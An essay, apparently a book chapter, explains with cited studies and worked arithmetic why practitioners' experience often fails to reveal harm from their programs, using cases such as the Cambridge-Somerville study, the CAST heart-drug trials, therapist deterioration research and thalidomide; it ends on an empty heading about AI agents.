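Some harm appears only after the practitioner has stopped seeing the client. Suppose a program causes ten extra bad outcomes for every 100 clients, spread evenly over the ten years after they join. If each client stays for six months, only one twentieth of the harm occurs while they are enrolled. Among a practitioner's 32 clients, the program would cause 3.2 extra bad outcomes, but the practitioner could expect to see only 0.16 of them, or about one for every six caseloads.

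An early benefit can make her record misleading. If the same program prevented two bad outcomes per 100 clients in the first six months and caused ten later, even a perfectly conducted six-month trial would show that it helped. She would have measured the short-term effect correctly but still be wrong about whether her clients were better off. Delay can also hide benefits, so a practitioner may give up on a program whose results come late.

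McCord reported the harm in Cambridge-Somerville some thirty years after the counselors had stopped visiting. A former counselor who heard then that one of the men was drinking heavily would have had little reason to connect the drinking with the visits.

Even during treatment, harm that builds up slowly is hard to connect to its cause. Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the additional deaths on encainide and flecainide occurred throughout the follow-up. A doctor had less reason to suspect the drug when a patient died after taking it for eight months without trouble than if patients had collapsed soon after their first dose.

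One doctor can also miss early harm if it is rare enough. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes CAST-II, a second phase in which the CAST researchers continued with moricizine and narrowed enrollment to patients at higher risk. They stopped early because 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks, compared with 3 of 660 without it. A doctor who started 20 such patients on the drug would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no deaths or cardiac arrests in those two weeks.

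### Pooling what practitioners know

Practitioners also learn from colleagues, conferences and case reports, and a whole profession sees far more than 1,090 people. Pooling their experience solves the problem of small numbers if they report all their cases and not just the memorable ones, but it doesn't correct mistakes that they all make.

Suppose again that 20% of people do badly without the program and 25% with it, but every practitioner believes that 30% would do badly without it, because clients arrive at a low point. A practitioner who sees 25% of her 32 clients do badly has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so she can conclude only tentatively that the program helps. If 100 practitioners combine their 3,200 clients, the margin shrinks to 1.5 points, and they will be almost certain that the program prevents bad outcomes, even though it causes them.

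Pooling works better when practitioners make different mistakes, because those who are too optimistic partly offset those who are too pessimistic. The benefit shrinks quickly if their errors are correlated. Naqvi and colleagues give a formula for studies of students who tend to resemble one another because they share a classroom, and it also applies here. If the errors of any two of k practitioners have a correlation of r, the group's average is only as reliable as that of k / [1 + (k − 1) × r] independent practitioners. With 100 practitioners and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100 / 20.8, or about five.

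The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide were prone to the same mistake because they had learned the same theory about premature beats, seen the same sign improve and read the same advertisements. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* reports that the philosopher Bennett Holman interprets the episode as a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests distorted what the profession believed. If he is right, any further doctors consulted would mostly have repeated what the companies had told them.

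Pratt and Moye report that the companies' existing pooled databases on the two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no indication of the danger. The CAST researchers detected it with about 730 patients on the drugs because they also had 725 similar patients on a placebo. The patients in the databases may have been healthier or followed for a shorter time, so the comparison with the trial is not exact.

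Even national death rates, which cover every practitioner's patients, did not reveal the harm from flecainide and encainide. Thomas Moore claimed in *Deadly Medicine* that these new drugs had killed as many Americans as a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tested this by comparing drug sales with deaths from coronary disease. The death rate fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They concluded that the figures ruled out a toll of between 6,000 and 25,000 deaths a year.

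That is good evidence against the largest estimates, but it doesn't show that the drugs were safe. Many people who took them may not have been recovering from a heart attack, and a smaller number of deaths could go unnoticed among all the other coronary deaths. Anderson and colleagues also found that total sales of this broad class of drugs did not grow when the new ones arrived, so the new drugs probably replaced older ones to a large extent. One of these older drugs, quinidine, also increased deaths. If doctors were mostly swapping one harmful drug for another, the national death rate would hardly have changed, even if the drugs were killing many patients.

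## Crediting the program with success and the client with failure

A bad outcome can lower a practitioner's opinion of a program only if she notices it and blames the program for it, and either step can fail. A doctor whose patient died on encainide knew about the death, but therapists and counselors usually have to judge from conversation whether a client is getting worse.

### Noticing that a client is worse

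*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists with a statistical rule at predicting which clients would deteriorate. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes the study in detail. Half of the forty therapists were trainees, and half were licensed professionals with an average of ten years' experience since their doctorates. After every session for three weeks, they judged whether the client would leave therapy worse off than when it began and whether the client was worse off already. The clients also filled in the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which rates distress and trouble in daily life from 0 to 180. The therapists did not see the scores, but they knew that the researchers would use them to decide who had deteriorated. The researchers reminded them that about 8% of clients would probably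 deteriorate.

Of the 550 clients, 40 ended therapy worse off. The therapists had predicted this for only three clients and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction, so the experienced therapists identified none of the clients who got worse. The statistical rule, which compared each client's scores with the progress the researchers expected, flagged 36 of the 40.

The comparison favored the rule, because the rule and the final verdict both relied on the OQ-45. The rule probably also raised many false alarms. Lambert (2016), in *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress*, reports that later trials flagged from about 18% to more than 40% of clients, depending on the clinic. If the rule flagged 18% of these 550 clients, it flagged 99, of whom 63 did not get worse. Including the four deteriorating clients it missed, it would have made 67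 errors, compared with the therapists' 41. A therapist who only wanted to be right as often as possible therefore had good reason to predict deterioration for almost nobody. For preventing harm, though, overlooking a client in decline is usually worse than checking on one who is fine.

That defense doesn't apply to the second question, about the present. According to Lambert, the therapists saw nearly 40% of clients as improved even though these clients reported more symptoms than at the start. He doesn't make clear whether he means 40% of all clients or 40% of those with more symptoms. Some therapists may have seen real progress that the questionnaire missed.

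Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the OQ-45, so he has a financial interest in the result. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) used the same questionnaire but a different method. Hatfield had helped to write the questionnaire's manual. They read therapists' notes at a large university counseling center where clients filled in the OQ-45 before each session. First they chose sessions at which a client scored at least 14 points worse than at intake, a change that measurement error is unlikely to produce. Then they looked for cases that should have been easier to spot, in which the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session.

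| What the therapist's note recorded | At least 14 points worse than at intake (70 notes) | At least 30 points worse than last session (41 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| The client was worse | 15 (21%) | 13 (32%) |
| No change | 6 (9%) | 2 (5%) |
| The client was better | 2 (3%) | 0 |
| The questionnaire score | 6 (9%) | 5 (12%) |
| None of these | 41 (59%) | 25 (61%) |

The last column adds up to more than 41 because some notes belong in two rows.

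These figures probably understate how much the therapists noticed. A therapist may see that a client is worse and not write it down, and one who copied the score into the note may have understood what it meant. Counting every note with a score as a case the therapist noticed raises the shares to 30% of the first group and at most 39% of the second. Some of the 70 may also only have had a bad day, since a client who fills in a questionnaire before every session has many chances to record one unusually bad score. A bad day is less likely to explain a 30-point jump, but most of those notes did not mention the jump either.

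Hatfield and colleagues also asked a different set of therapists how they know that a client has deteriorated. Of the 36 who gave usable answers, 32 mentioned worsening symptoms, which the notes often left out. Eleven said they would discuss the deterioration with the client. In the 21 notes from the first group that recorded a decline or a score, only one therapist had written about exploring it, and five had written that they would continue treatment as usual. The survey is weak evidence because few of the 300 therapists who received it replied.

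Colleagues may not catch what a therapist misses. A therapist writing in Psychotherapy Networker's *When Therapy Is Going Nowhere* admits to keeping progress notes instead of tracking outcomes. The article adds that therapists save consultations for crises, so they seldom tell anyone about clients who are merely stuck.

Therapists do know that some clients get worse. In *No self‐serving bias in therapists' evaluations of clients' premature treatment termination*, Dandachi‐FitzGerald, Meijs and colleagues (2021) asked 91 Dutch psychologists and psychotherapists how clients fare. Those asked about their own clients estimated on average that 7.8% deteriorate, almost exactly the rate that Hannan and colleagues measured. Therapists seem to have difficulty recognizing which clients those are.

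Many therapists also have a high opinion of their own work. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, asked therapists to compare their skills with those of others in their profession. A quarter put themselves in the top tenth, and none thought they were below average. The sample was 129 people, according to Brown (2016), in *Are You Any Good…as a Therapist?*.

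Lambert adds that therapists believe about 85% of their clients improve, whereas about two thirds measurably improve in clinical trials and one third in routine care. The measured figures use a stricter standard, so a client whose OQ-45 score improves by ten points may rightly tell her therapist that she feels better but not count as improved. The Dutch therapists were also more modest, estimating that 68% of their own clients improve and rating their own skill at about 64 on a scale where 50 was average and 75 above average.

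### Explaining the failures they do notice

*One-sided attribution* means crediting the program for good outcomes and blaming the client for bad ones. It resembles self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on someone or something else.

In *Therapists' Attributions for Client Premature Termination*, Murdock, Edwards and Murdock (2010) surveyed therapists about why clients drop out and found a self-serving pattern in their answers. In a second study, therapists read about clients who had quit. Those who read about a client described as their own put more blame on the client, while those who read about another therapist's client put more blame on the therapist.

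When Dandachi‐FitzGerald and colleagues repeated the second study, they found no such bias. Their participants read about two women who had made good progress and then phoned to end therapy without giving a reason. The participants rated possible causes from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Causes related to the therapist averaged 4.5 when the women were the participant's own clients and 4.3 when they were someone else's. The difference was small, and self-serving bias would have made the first number lower, not higher. Causes related to the client averaged 4.6 for the participant's own clients and 4.5 for someone else's.

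The two studies are not quite comparable. Dandachi‐FitzGerald and colleagues could not get the original case descriptions and had to write their own. About 65% of their participants thought it at least somewhat likely that the women left because they felt better, so many may not have seen a failure that needed excusing. Therapists with a strong need for certainty did blame the therapist less when the client was their own. But that was one of twelve correlations the researchers examined, so it could easily be due to chance.

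Both experiments tested whether therapists excuse themselves more readily than they excuse colleagues. A therapist who blamed the client for every therapist's failures would show no such bias, but those failures still wouldn't weaken her faith in therapy. To detect one-sided attribution, researchers would have to compare how the same people explain successes and failures, as Dandachi‐FitzGerald and colleagues suggest for future work.

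In a small study, Werbart and colleagues interviewed three therapists and their clients about three successful treatments and three unsuccessful ones. Therapists and clients told similar stories about the successes but different ones about the failures. The clients said they had felt mistrust and had not felt understood, while the therapists said the client had resisted or had avoided talking about traumatic experiences. Six cases are too few to show how common this difference is.

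A larger study by Westmacott and colleagues, *Client and therapist views of contextual factors related to termination from psychotherapy*, collected parallel answers from 83 clients and their 35 therapists. When clients and therapists had agreed to stop, they gave the same reasons. When the client had quit without such an agreement, they disagreed most about dissatisfaction. Clients gave more weight than their therapists did to reasons such as feeling that therapy was making things worse. But the therapists also underestimated how much some of these clients thought they had improved.

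Therapists sometimes blame themselves instead of the client. *A Structured Approach to Processing Clients’ Unilateral Termination Decisions* points out that a therapist may worry that she caused a client to leave, and that this can damage her confidence. Self-blame can also protect a program, because a counselor who decides that she delivered it badly has another reason not to doubt the program itself.

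### Labels that absorb failures

Practitioners have ready-made terms for clients who do not improve, such as "resistant", "unmotivated" and "not ready". Judith Beck's textbook *Cognitive Therapy for Challenging Problems* (2005) opens by describing some patients as seemingly "unwilling to engage sufficiently in treatment" and others as clinging to distorted beliefs. Beck sensibly concludes that therapists must adapt the treatment, but practitioners can also use the same descriptions as a reason not to change it.

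Suppose that 50 of a program's 100 clients do well, and the staff decide afterwards that 30 of the other 50 were not ready. The success rate among "ready" clients is then 50 out of 70, or 71%. The next year the program gets worse, and only 40 of 100 clients do well. If the staff decide that 44 of the 60 failures were not ready, the success rate is 40 out of 56, which is still 71%. This can happen without any dishonesty if the staff judge readiness after they know how each client did.

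Practitioners could avoid this problem by recording at intake whether they judge each client ready. Suppose they judge 30 of 100 clients not ready, and 15 of those 30 do well anyway. If 50 clients do well overall, then 35 of the 70 "ready" clients did well, which is also 50%. The practitioners would learn that their judgment of readiness did not predict which clients would do well.

The belief that clients get worse before they get better can hide failures in the same way, because it leads practitioners to see a decline as a sign of progress. Lambert reports that clients who recover rarely get reliably worse first.

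A program can cause the resistance that its staff blame for its failure. *Training Implications of Harmful Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Castonguay, Boswell and colleagues, 2010) describes research on cognitive therapy in which some clients were reluctant to accept the therapist's explanation of their problems or to do the exercises. The therapists often responded by pushing the method harder, which seemed to make the clients more reluctant. A therapist who records such a client as resistant may be treating an effect of the therapy as the reason it failed. This evidence is correlational, so it's also possible that therapists pushed hardest with the most difficult clients, who would have done badly anyway.

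A client may also be right to resist. Rennie notes that cognitive-behavior therapists recognize that some clients consciously refuse a therapist's suggestion because they justifiably judge that it is not in their interest. Other clients who seem resistant have not understood what the counselor wants or lack the skills to do it. If a program is harmful, the clients who refuse to cooperate may be protecting themselves.

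### What one-sided counting does to confidence

Suppose a practitioner thinks there is an 80% chance that her program helps and a 20% chance that it harms. Without the program, 60% of clients would succeed. With it, 70% succeed if it helps and 50% if it harms. She then sees ten clients, of whom five succeed and five fail.

Her odds that the program helps start at 80 to 20, or 4. A success is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely if the program helps as if it harms, so each success should multiply her odds by 1.4. A failure is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely, so each failure should multiply them by 0.6:

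*counting every client: 4 × 1.4⁵ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 1.67, which is a probability of 63%*

*counting only the successes: 4 × 1.4⁵ ≈ 21.5, which is a probability of 96%*

The same ten clients should have made her less confident, but if she blames every failure on the client, she becomes almost certain. Even if she explains away only two of the five failures and counts the other three, she ends up at 82%, slightly more confident than when she began.

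More experience makes the error larger. If half of her clients continue to succeed, her confidence that the program helps will be:

| Clients seen | Counting every client | Counting only the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 96% |
| 20 | 41% | 99.1% |
| 40 | 11% | 99.97% |

Ignoring failures would be a mistake even if the program helped. Before she meets her next client, she should put the probability of success at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%. A success should raise her confidence from 80% to about 85%, and a failure should lower it to about 71%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 80%, so she should expect no change on average. If she ignores failures, her confidence will be about 85% after a success and still 80% after a failure. That averages about 83%, so she can expect to become more confident on average before she even meets the client.

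Unlike most practitioners, she also knows in this example that a 70% success rate means the program helps and a 50% rate means it harms. A real practitioner who counts every client fairly will learn her success rate, but she still has to find out how many clients would have succeeded without her.

### When the client is the reason

Some failures are weak evidence about a program. If a client relapses after a death in the family, and would probably have relapsed whether the program was good or bad, the practitioner can reasonably set the case aside. She then has to set aside similar successes too, such as the client who recovered because he found a job. If she sets aside three failures and three successes out of the ten, she is left with two of each, and her confidence should fall from 80% to 74%.

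Differences between clients can be far larger than the effect of most programs. In the prison-visit trials, they help explain why untreated teenagers reoffended so much more often in California than in New Jersey. In interviews summarized by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, clients sometimes gave outside reasons for a lack of progress, including illness, bereavement and the end of relationships. They also mentioned difficulty trusting the therapist.

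Lambert reports that clients whose therapy is going badly fall into three groups of about equal size. One group has problems with the therapist or with motivation, another has problems outside therapy such as little support or stressful events, and the last has all of these. So a therapist who blames outside circumstances will often be right that the client has such problems, but they may not be what made the client worse.

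A practitioner can also be right about which clients fail and still be wrong about her program. Suppose that half of 100 clients come from stable homes and half from unstable ones:

| | Do well without the program | Do well with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clients from stable homes | 40 | 35 |
| 50 clients from unstable homes | 20 | 15 |

With the program, 50 clients do badly, and 35 of them come from unstable homes. A counselor who says that most of her failures have difficult families is correct. But only 40 clients would have done badly without the program, so it caused ten extra failures, five among clients from unstable homes and five among the rest. Although family background explains most of the difference in outcomes between clients, it doesn't explain those ten failures.

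To find out whether the client or the program is responsible for a failure, a practitioner has to compare similar clients who did and did not get the program. Suppose the staff call some clients "not ready" at intake, and 30% of them do well in the program. If 30% of equally unready clients also do well without it, the staff are right that the program is not to blame. If 45% do well without it, the program is harming them. The staff's label predicts failure in the program equally well in both cases, so its accuracy does not show whether the program is harmful.

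Comparing practitioners can help too. *Predicting Therapist Effectiveness From Their Own Practice-Based Evidence* used the outcomes of 3,540 clients to compare 59 therapists, after adjusting for differences between their clients. If one counselor calls far more of her clients "resistant" than colleagues with similar clients do, the cause is probably something she does or how she uses the word. The adjustment covers only recorded traits, though, and the comparison can't expose a harmful program if all the counselors use it.

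A practitioner can also change what she does and see whether the client's supposed trait changes. If a court's most resistant teenagers cooperate when a different officer takes over, their resistance was at least partly a reaction to the first one. The court should randomly assign who gets the new officer and when, because people usually try something new when a client is at a low point and likely to improve anyway. In experiments of this general kind, warning therapists about clients at risk of deteriorating has reduced deterioration, which suggests that clients' problems do not make it inevitable.

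### Reactions to findings of harm

People who believe in a program can explain away an unfavorable study much as they explain away a client who failed. After McCord reported on the Cambridge-Somerville study, she received angry phone calls, and people yelled at her in public about her work. Brandon Welsh and Heather Paterson pieced this together from her papers, according to a Northeastern University article. People took it badly partly because the findings contradicted what everyone expected, according to the same article.

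McCord's sex may also have affected the response to her results. Welsh and Paterson found that she had met with some prejudice, but they could not establish how much it influenced that response. McCord told her assistants to call her "Dr. McCord", without her first name, in letters to the participants because she feared that fewer men would take part if they knew she was a woman.

Northeastern's article attributes the hostility to the public and to academics, so it is not direct evidence of how practitioners reacted. The prison staff who told Petrosino and colleagues that the research did not apply to their own visits are a clearer case of practitioners defending a program. The staff could be right about any one prison, but showing that would require a comparison group there.

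In *Why many clinical psychologists are resistant to evidence-based practice* (2013), Lilienfeld, Ritschel and colleagues examined why therapists distrust controlled research. One reason is *naive realism*, in which a therapist sees a client change and concludes that the therapy must have caused it. Another is that supporters of an untested therapy often expect skeptics to prove that it doesn't work, when the supporters should have to show that it does. Lilienfeld and colleagues argue that such attitudes usually don't come from ignorance or hostility to science, and they criticize researchers who dismiss them.

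Researchers can misuse the word "resistant" just as therapists do, by dismissing all criticism of their findings as wounded pride. Some objections to McCord's findings were sound, including Gottfredson's observation that the treated boys had started at a slight disadvantage. A fairer test is whether critics would have raised the same objection to a favorable result. It would be inconsistent, for example, to reject a study of 506 men as too small but rely on a counselor's memories of 32 boys.

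## When practitioner experience does reveal harm

Experience does teach some practitioners to recognize harm. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and listed the signs they relied on. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training program.

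Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, use these nurses as an example of experience at its best. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied skilled experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they mostly agreed. Both accept that intuition is a form of recognition. The nurse recognizes a sick baby in much the same way as anyone recognizes that a friend looks tired. For that to work, two conditions must hold:

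1. The environment is regular enough to provide reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen.
2. The practitioner has had a good opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker is regular because good bets win more often in the long run. The price of an individual stock is not, because any reliable public sign of its future would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein find that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

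A professional can be expert at one task and not at another. A 1992 review placed nurses and physicians both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it, depending on the task. Psychotherapists may get plenty of feedback on a client's short-term responses, but the feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous.

A nurse who suspects that a baby has an infection soon gets a blood test that shows whether she was right. But if her unit gives every baby a preventive drug, she has no test that would show how a baby would have done without it, so she can't tell whether the drug does more harm than good. She could be very good at spotting sick babies and still not know that the drug was making some of them sick.

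### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, so that experience teaches the right lessons. In a *wicked* environment, the feedback is missing or misleading, and people are likely to learn the wrong lessons. In one of his examples, which Kahneman and Klein retell, a physician in the early 20th century often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients. Many of those he picked out did develop typhoid, because he had infected them.

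Some invented numbers show how convincing this could be. Suppose the physician has 100 patients and examines the tongues of 20 whom he suspects. His hunches are worthless, and 5% of patients would develop typhoid anyway:

| | Patients | Would have developed typhoid anyway | Developed typhoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected and examined | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| Not suspected | 80 | 4 | 4 |

Typhoid is eight times as common among the patients he suspected (40% against 5%). He has a comparison group, and the difference is real, but he credits his foresight for what his hands caused. If he wrote down his suspicions and then tossed a coin to decide which of the suspected patients to examine, he would find that his suspicions predicted typhoid only among the patients he touched. Without such a test, he would become more confident with practice while infecting more people.

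Similarly, a probation officer who expects a teenager to break the rules may watch him more closely, and will then catch more violations.

Writers use "wicked" in different ways. Daryl Chow, a psychologist who trains therapists, counts poker as wicked because a player can make a good decision and still lose. But luck mainly slows learning, and a poker player who sees enough hands can overcome it. Misleading feedback is more dangerous because extra experience reinforces the error. A counselor whose clients arrive at a low point gets feedback that is quick, clear and misleading, since most soon improve whether or not she helps.

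### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the standard example of doctors discovering a harm without a trial. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked it to babies born with missing or severely shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany that November.

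The harm was unusually easy to notice. Limb defects of this kind were so rare without the drug that a doctor might never have seen one. They were also obvious at birth, within months of the mother taking the drug, and only women who took it during a short stretch of early pregnancy were at risk.

For example, suppose a drug causes such a defect in 2% of exposed babies, while only one baby in 50,000 has it otherwise. An obstetrician who delivers 100 exposed babies can expect two with the defect, and has about a 60% chance of seeing at least two. Without the drug, the chance of seeing two or more would be about one in 500,000. Even if 10,000 obstetricians each delivered 100 babies, there would be only about a 2% chance that any of them would see two or more cases.

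Another drug might harm just as many pregnancies by causing miscarriages. If 15% of the women would have miscarried anyway, the drug raises the figure to 17%. An obstetrician with 100 patients would expect 17 miscarriages instead of 15, but she would see 17 or more about a third of the time even if none of them took the drug. By the sample size formula, researchers would need about 5,300 women in each group to detect the increase reliably. A single doctor therefore has almost no chance of noticing the second drug's harm, although she has a good chance of noticing the first's. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide were like the second drug.

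A cluster of rare defects shows that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a doctor interviews ten mothers of affected babies and finds that all ten took a certain drug. The chance of this happening by coincidence is one in ten billion if 10% of pregnant women take the drug, but about 35% if 90% do. So the doctor also has to find out how many mothers of healthy babies took it. This comparison needs far fewer people than a trial of a common harm would.

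Even when practitioners notice a harm, they may notice it too late, as they did with thalidomide. The drug had been on sale for about four years before Lenz and McBride raised the alarm, and it injured thousands of children.

### How large an effect must be

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, proposed a rule for deciding when a treatment's effect is obvious enough without a randomised trial. They compare the *signal*, which is the change after treatment, with the *noise*, which is the change that would be expected anyway. The measure is a rate ratio:

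*rate ratio = rate of change with treatment / rate of change without it*

One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother covered the clear nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, 720 ten-second periods had passed without it coming loose. Counting half an event instead of none avoids dividing by zero and gives a ratio of 1 / (0.5/720) = 1,440. The technique succeeded for 15 of 19 children in a later series.

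They suggest that an effect is very likely to be real if the rate ratio is above 10 and chance alone would produce the difference less than 1% of the time. They call this a rule of thumb and ask for more research on where to set the limit.

The limit of 10 is meant to rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated people as the explanation. Suppose a hidden trait makes a bad outcome four times as likely, and 60% of treated people have it but only 20% of untreated people. A harmless treatment will then appear to multiply the risk by (1 + 0.6 × 3) / (1 + 0.2 × 3) = 1.75. Even if every treated person had the trait and no untreated person did, the false ratio would be only 4. To produce a false ratio of 10, a trait would have to make the outcome at least ten times as likely, and few traits do. Ratios around 2 are much weaker evidence of a real effect. Glasziou and colleagues mention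 hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene as treatments for which non-randomised evidence, with ratios of about that size, badly misled doctors.

The rule also depends on how predictable the condition is. A bead that has not moved for hours, or a birthmark that has not changed for ten years, shows almost no random variation. Depression fluctuates, so an improvement or decline after treatment is much harder to interpret. An arrest is even harder to interpret, because it is a single event that may or may not happen.

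Glasziou and colleagues wrote about benefits, but the arithmetic works equally well for harm. Here are the harms from earlier sections, with the imaginary drug that causes limb defects:

| Harm | Without the program | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously bad outcomes in the Cambridge-Somerville study | 32% | 42% | 1.3 |
| Reoffending after prison visits, pooled trials | 27% | 39% | 1.4 |
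| Deaths on encainide or flecainide | 3.5% | 8.3% | 2.4 |
| Limb defects from the imaginary drug | 0.002% | 2% | 1,000 |

Only the last comes close to 10. A common harm can't reach 10 on this measure. If 27% of teenagers reoffend without a prison visit, visits that made every teenager reoffend would have a ratio of only 1/0.27 = 3.7. If we instead count the teenagers who don't reoffend, the visits would have to cut their share from 73% to about 7% to reach a ratio of 10, so a program could do a great deal of damage and still fall well short.

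When harm follows quickly, even a few cases can reveal it. Suppose a patient collapses within ten minutes of an injection, after ten years without collapsing. Ten years contain about 526,000 ten-minute periods, so the rate ratio is over a million, and the doctor is right to suspect the injection. But if people collapse about once every ten years for other reasons, about ten of every five million harmless injections would be followed by a collapse within ten minutes. A single case is therefore weaker evidence if someone has picked it out of millions.

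*Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* (Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel, 2023) points out that some events can be attributed to a treatment without a comparison group, because they can happen only to people who get the treatment. A surgeon who finds a sponge inside a patient knows that an operation put it there. Surgery harmed that patient, but the operation may still have saved his life, and surgery may still help most people who have it. Similarly, if a boy breaks his leg on a program's camping trip, the trip caused that injury, but whether the program leads to more injuries overall depends on what the boys would have been doing at home.

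### Whether therapists improve with practice

In a 20-year study of more than 4,000 therapists, most felt they had developed professionally over their careers. If they were learning from experience which methods help and which do harm, their later clients should do better than their earlier ones.

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) tested this with records from the counseling center of a large American university. The records covered 170 therapists and 6,591 of their patients, with an average of 4.7 years of data per therapist and a maximum of 18. Patients filled in the OQ-45 before every session, and therapists could see the scores. The center assigned patients mainly by which therapist was free, so experienced therapists did not systematically get easier or harder cases.

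The average patient improved by about 17 points, or 0.94 standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores are spread). Part of this was surely regression to the mean, because the study included only patients whose first score was in the clinical range. This regression should affect a therapist's early and late patients about equally, so it matters less when comparing the two.

With each year of a therapist's experience, patients' average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.021. That is about a fifth of a point a year on the OQ-45, or one fewer successful outcome for every 148 patients. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for how distressed patients were at the start, how long they stayed in therapy, the therapist's age and the size of the caseload. The decline is too small to matter much, but the study provides no evidence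 that therapists improve on average.

About 39% of the therapists did seem to improve. Many of them may have been lucky, since half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer. If the true yearly changes follow a bell curve, the study's estimate of how much they vary implies that only about a quarter of the therapists were really improving, mostly by very little.

The one apparent benefit of experience was that patients became slightly less likely to leave after one or two sessions. The original paper described its coding of early departures backwards, which would have reversed this result, but *Correction to Goldberg et al. (2016)* (2023) fixed the description. Experienced therapists' average results could look worse if they keep some difficult patients who would otherwise have left. The researchers tested this and found that changes in early departures did not explain the decline.

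The study has other limits. These therapists were already getting results comparable to those in clinical trials, so they may have had little room to improve. Students who came in later years may also have been harder to help in ways their first scores did not show.

Later research has also mostly found that therapists don't improve much with experience. A 2022 German replication found largely no association between experience and outcome, according to FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in an atlas of replications. A 2016 study at a center with a clearer system of feedback suggested that therapists can improve.

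Chow describes a more favorable 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan. They examined 45 trainees and 192 clients over 16 years at an American university service where supervisors reviewed recordings of sessions. Clients were less distressed when their trainees had more hours of supervised practice, a small to moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But a trainee's hours also increase as each client's therapy continues, so the result may partly reflect clients improving over time. The benefit of experience was no greater for clients a trainee saw later, which suggests that what trainees learned with one client did not carry over to the next.

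These studies measure whether results improve and do not test whether therapists can detect harm. Still, the therapists in the Goldberg study got regular feedback from the OQ-45 on how each patient was doing, which is more than most practitioners get. They could not learn from it whether the patient would have improved more with a different method or with no treatment.

### What practitioners know that trials miss

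Trials also miss things. In *Randomised trials in context*, Pearce, Raman and Turner (2015) describe four problems: results may not apply elsewhere, bias can affect how researchers run a trial, researchers may run the wrong trials, and they may run the right ones badly. They say none of these problems is built into the method. Practitioners know their clients and how the program works day to day, so they can sometimes see such problems when the researchers don't.

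One thing they may notice is harm to a particular kind of client. Suppose a program asks clients to describe their worst experiences to a group. This helps most people but harms those who have recently survived violence:

| | Do well without the program | Do well with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 other clients | 54 (60%) | 63 (70%) |
| 10 recent survivors of violence | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) |
| All 100 clients | 60 | 66 |

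A trial that reported only the average would show a benefit of 6 percentage points. A therapist who had watched several survivors panic during the exercise and then stop coming would know that something had gone wrong for them, and she would have a plausible idea of why. She would have good reason to think that the exercise was harming some clients despite the average benefit.

She would not yet know that the program had left them worse off. Some useful treatments are upsetting at first, and survivors who drop out might have struggled anyway. To test her idea, researchers could compare survivors who did the exercise with similar survivors who did not. With an effect this large, they would need only about 40 survivors in each group. An ordinary trial would need about 400 people in each group to include that many survivors, if survivors are a tenth of all clients. Without the therapist's suggestion,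 the researchers might never have thought to study survivors separately.

Practitioners also know how a program is delivered. A Cambridge-Somerville counselor would have known that he seldom saw a boy alone, even though the program was supposed to provide "directed friendship." If a trial finds no benefit and the staff say they skipped half the sessions, there is good reason to doubt that the trial tested the program as designed. But this does not show that the full program would have worked, and if the program was harmful, more sessions might have done more harm.

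Practitioners can sometimes see how harm happens, too. A counselor at one of the summer camps might have watched one boy teach another to steal. That would have been evidence for what McCord suspected about the camps decades later, when she had figures. But the counselor could not have known whether the second boy would have learned to steal from his friends at home, or how many other boys the camp had kept out of trouble.

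The therapist in the example still can't infer the program's average effect from this knowledge, because she has no comparison group. Her report that the exercise distressed certain clients is worth taking seriously because she saw it happen, and it deserves much more weight than her report that the program does no harm.

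## What an AI agent's record of its effects on people leaves out

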